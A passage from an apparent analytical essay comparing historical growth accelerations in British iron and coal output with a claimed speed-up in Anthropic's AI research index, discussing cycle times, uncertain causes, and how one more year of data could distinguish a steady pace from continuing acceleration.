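| Iron output | Coalbrookdale's pumping engine, early 1740s | 0.25% a year | 4% a year from the 1750s | 10 to 45 years |
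| Anthropic's index scores | Claude Code, February 2025 | 15 points a year | 29 points a year from October 2025 | 8 months |

The delay for iron depends on whether the rise starts with the gradual growth of the 1750s or the sudden expansion after 1785. Coal's delay is uncertain too, because there are too few estimates for the years between 1700 and 1831 to date a change precisely.

Cycle time explains part of the difference. Each round of the older loop took roughly three to ten years, and coal went through at least a dozen rounds before its growth rate clearly rose. Anthropic's eight months were long enough for only about two four-month training runs. AI still took far fewer rounds, probably because it does a large share of the work it speeds up. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, whereas pumping was only a small part of mining.

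The table doesn't prove that the new technology caused the faster growth in any row. Iron sped up mainly because ironmasters learned to replace charcoal with coal, and most furnaces still relied on waterwheels when the growth began. Coal's growth after 1831 coincided with railways, a larger population and better engines. Historians have studied these causes for generations and still disagree. METR had eleven weeks and a year of data but, unlike the historians, could interview the people doing the work.

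### What one year of faster progress can show

British coal output grew almost four times as fast between 1858 and 1860 as it did on average from 1854 to 1867, perhaps partly because of better counting. Anyone who took those two years as a new trend would have been badly wrong. AI benchmark results can mislead in similar ways, since a developer can change how it tests its models or release an unusually large model.

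Even a real speed-up in AI research may happen only once. Iron output grew much faster after 1785, but its doubling time hardly changed between about 1800 and 1850. An ironmaster in 1790 could have seen that output was accelerating but had no way to know that the acceleration would soon stop.

Over a short period, a line with one bend can look almost the same as an exponential curve. Epoch AI faces this problem when it tests for acceleration in AI by comparing seven shapes of trend, including these two and a straight line.

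Suppose Anthropic's index was rising 15 points a year in October 2025, and the pace then either jumps to 29 points a year and stays there, or rises continuously to about 50 points a year by October 2026. Both paths add about 29 points over the year. They differ most around the middle of the year, when the jump has added 14.5 points and the continuous rise about 10. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, scored roughly 13 points above the previous October's level, which is between the two.

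Another year of data would make it easy to tell a steady pace from an accelerating one. If the pace stays at 29 points a year, the index will have risen 58 points by October 2027, but if it keeps accelerating at the same rate, the rise will be about 125. Even the larger rise would count as self-sustaining only if the staff, chips and money going into the research hadn't also started to grow faster.
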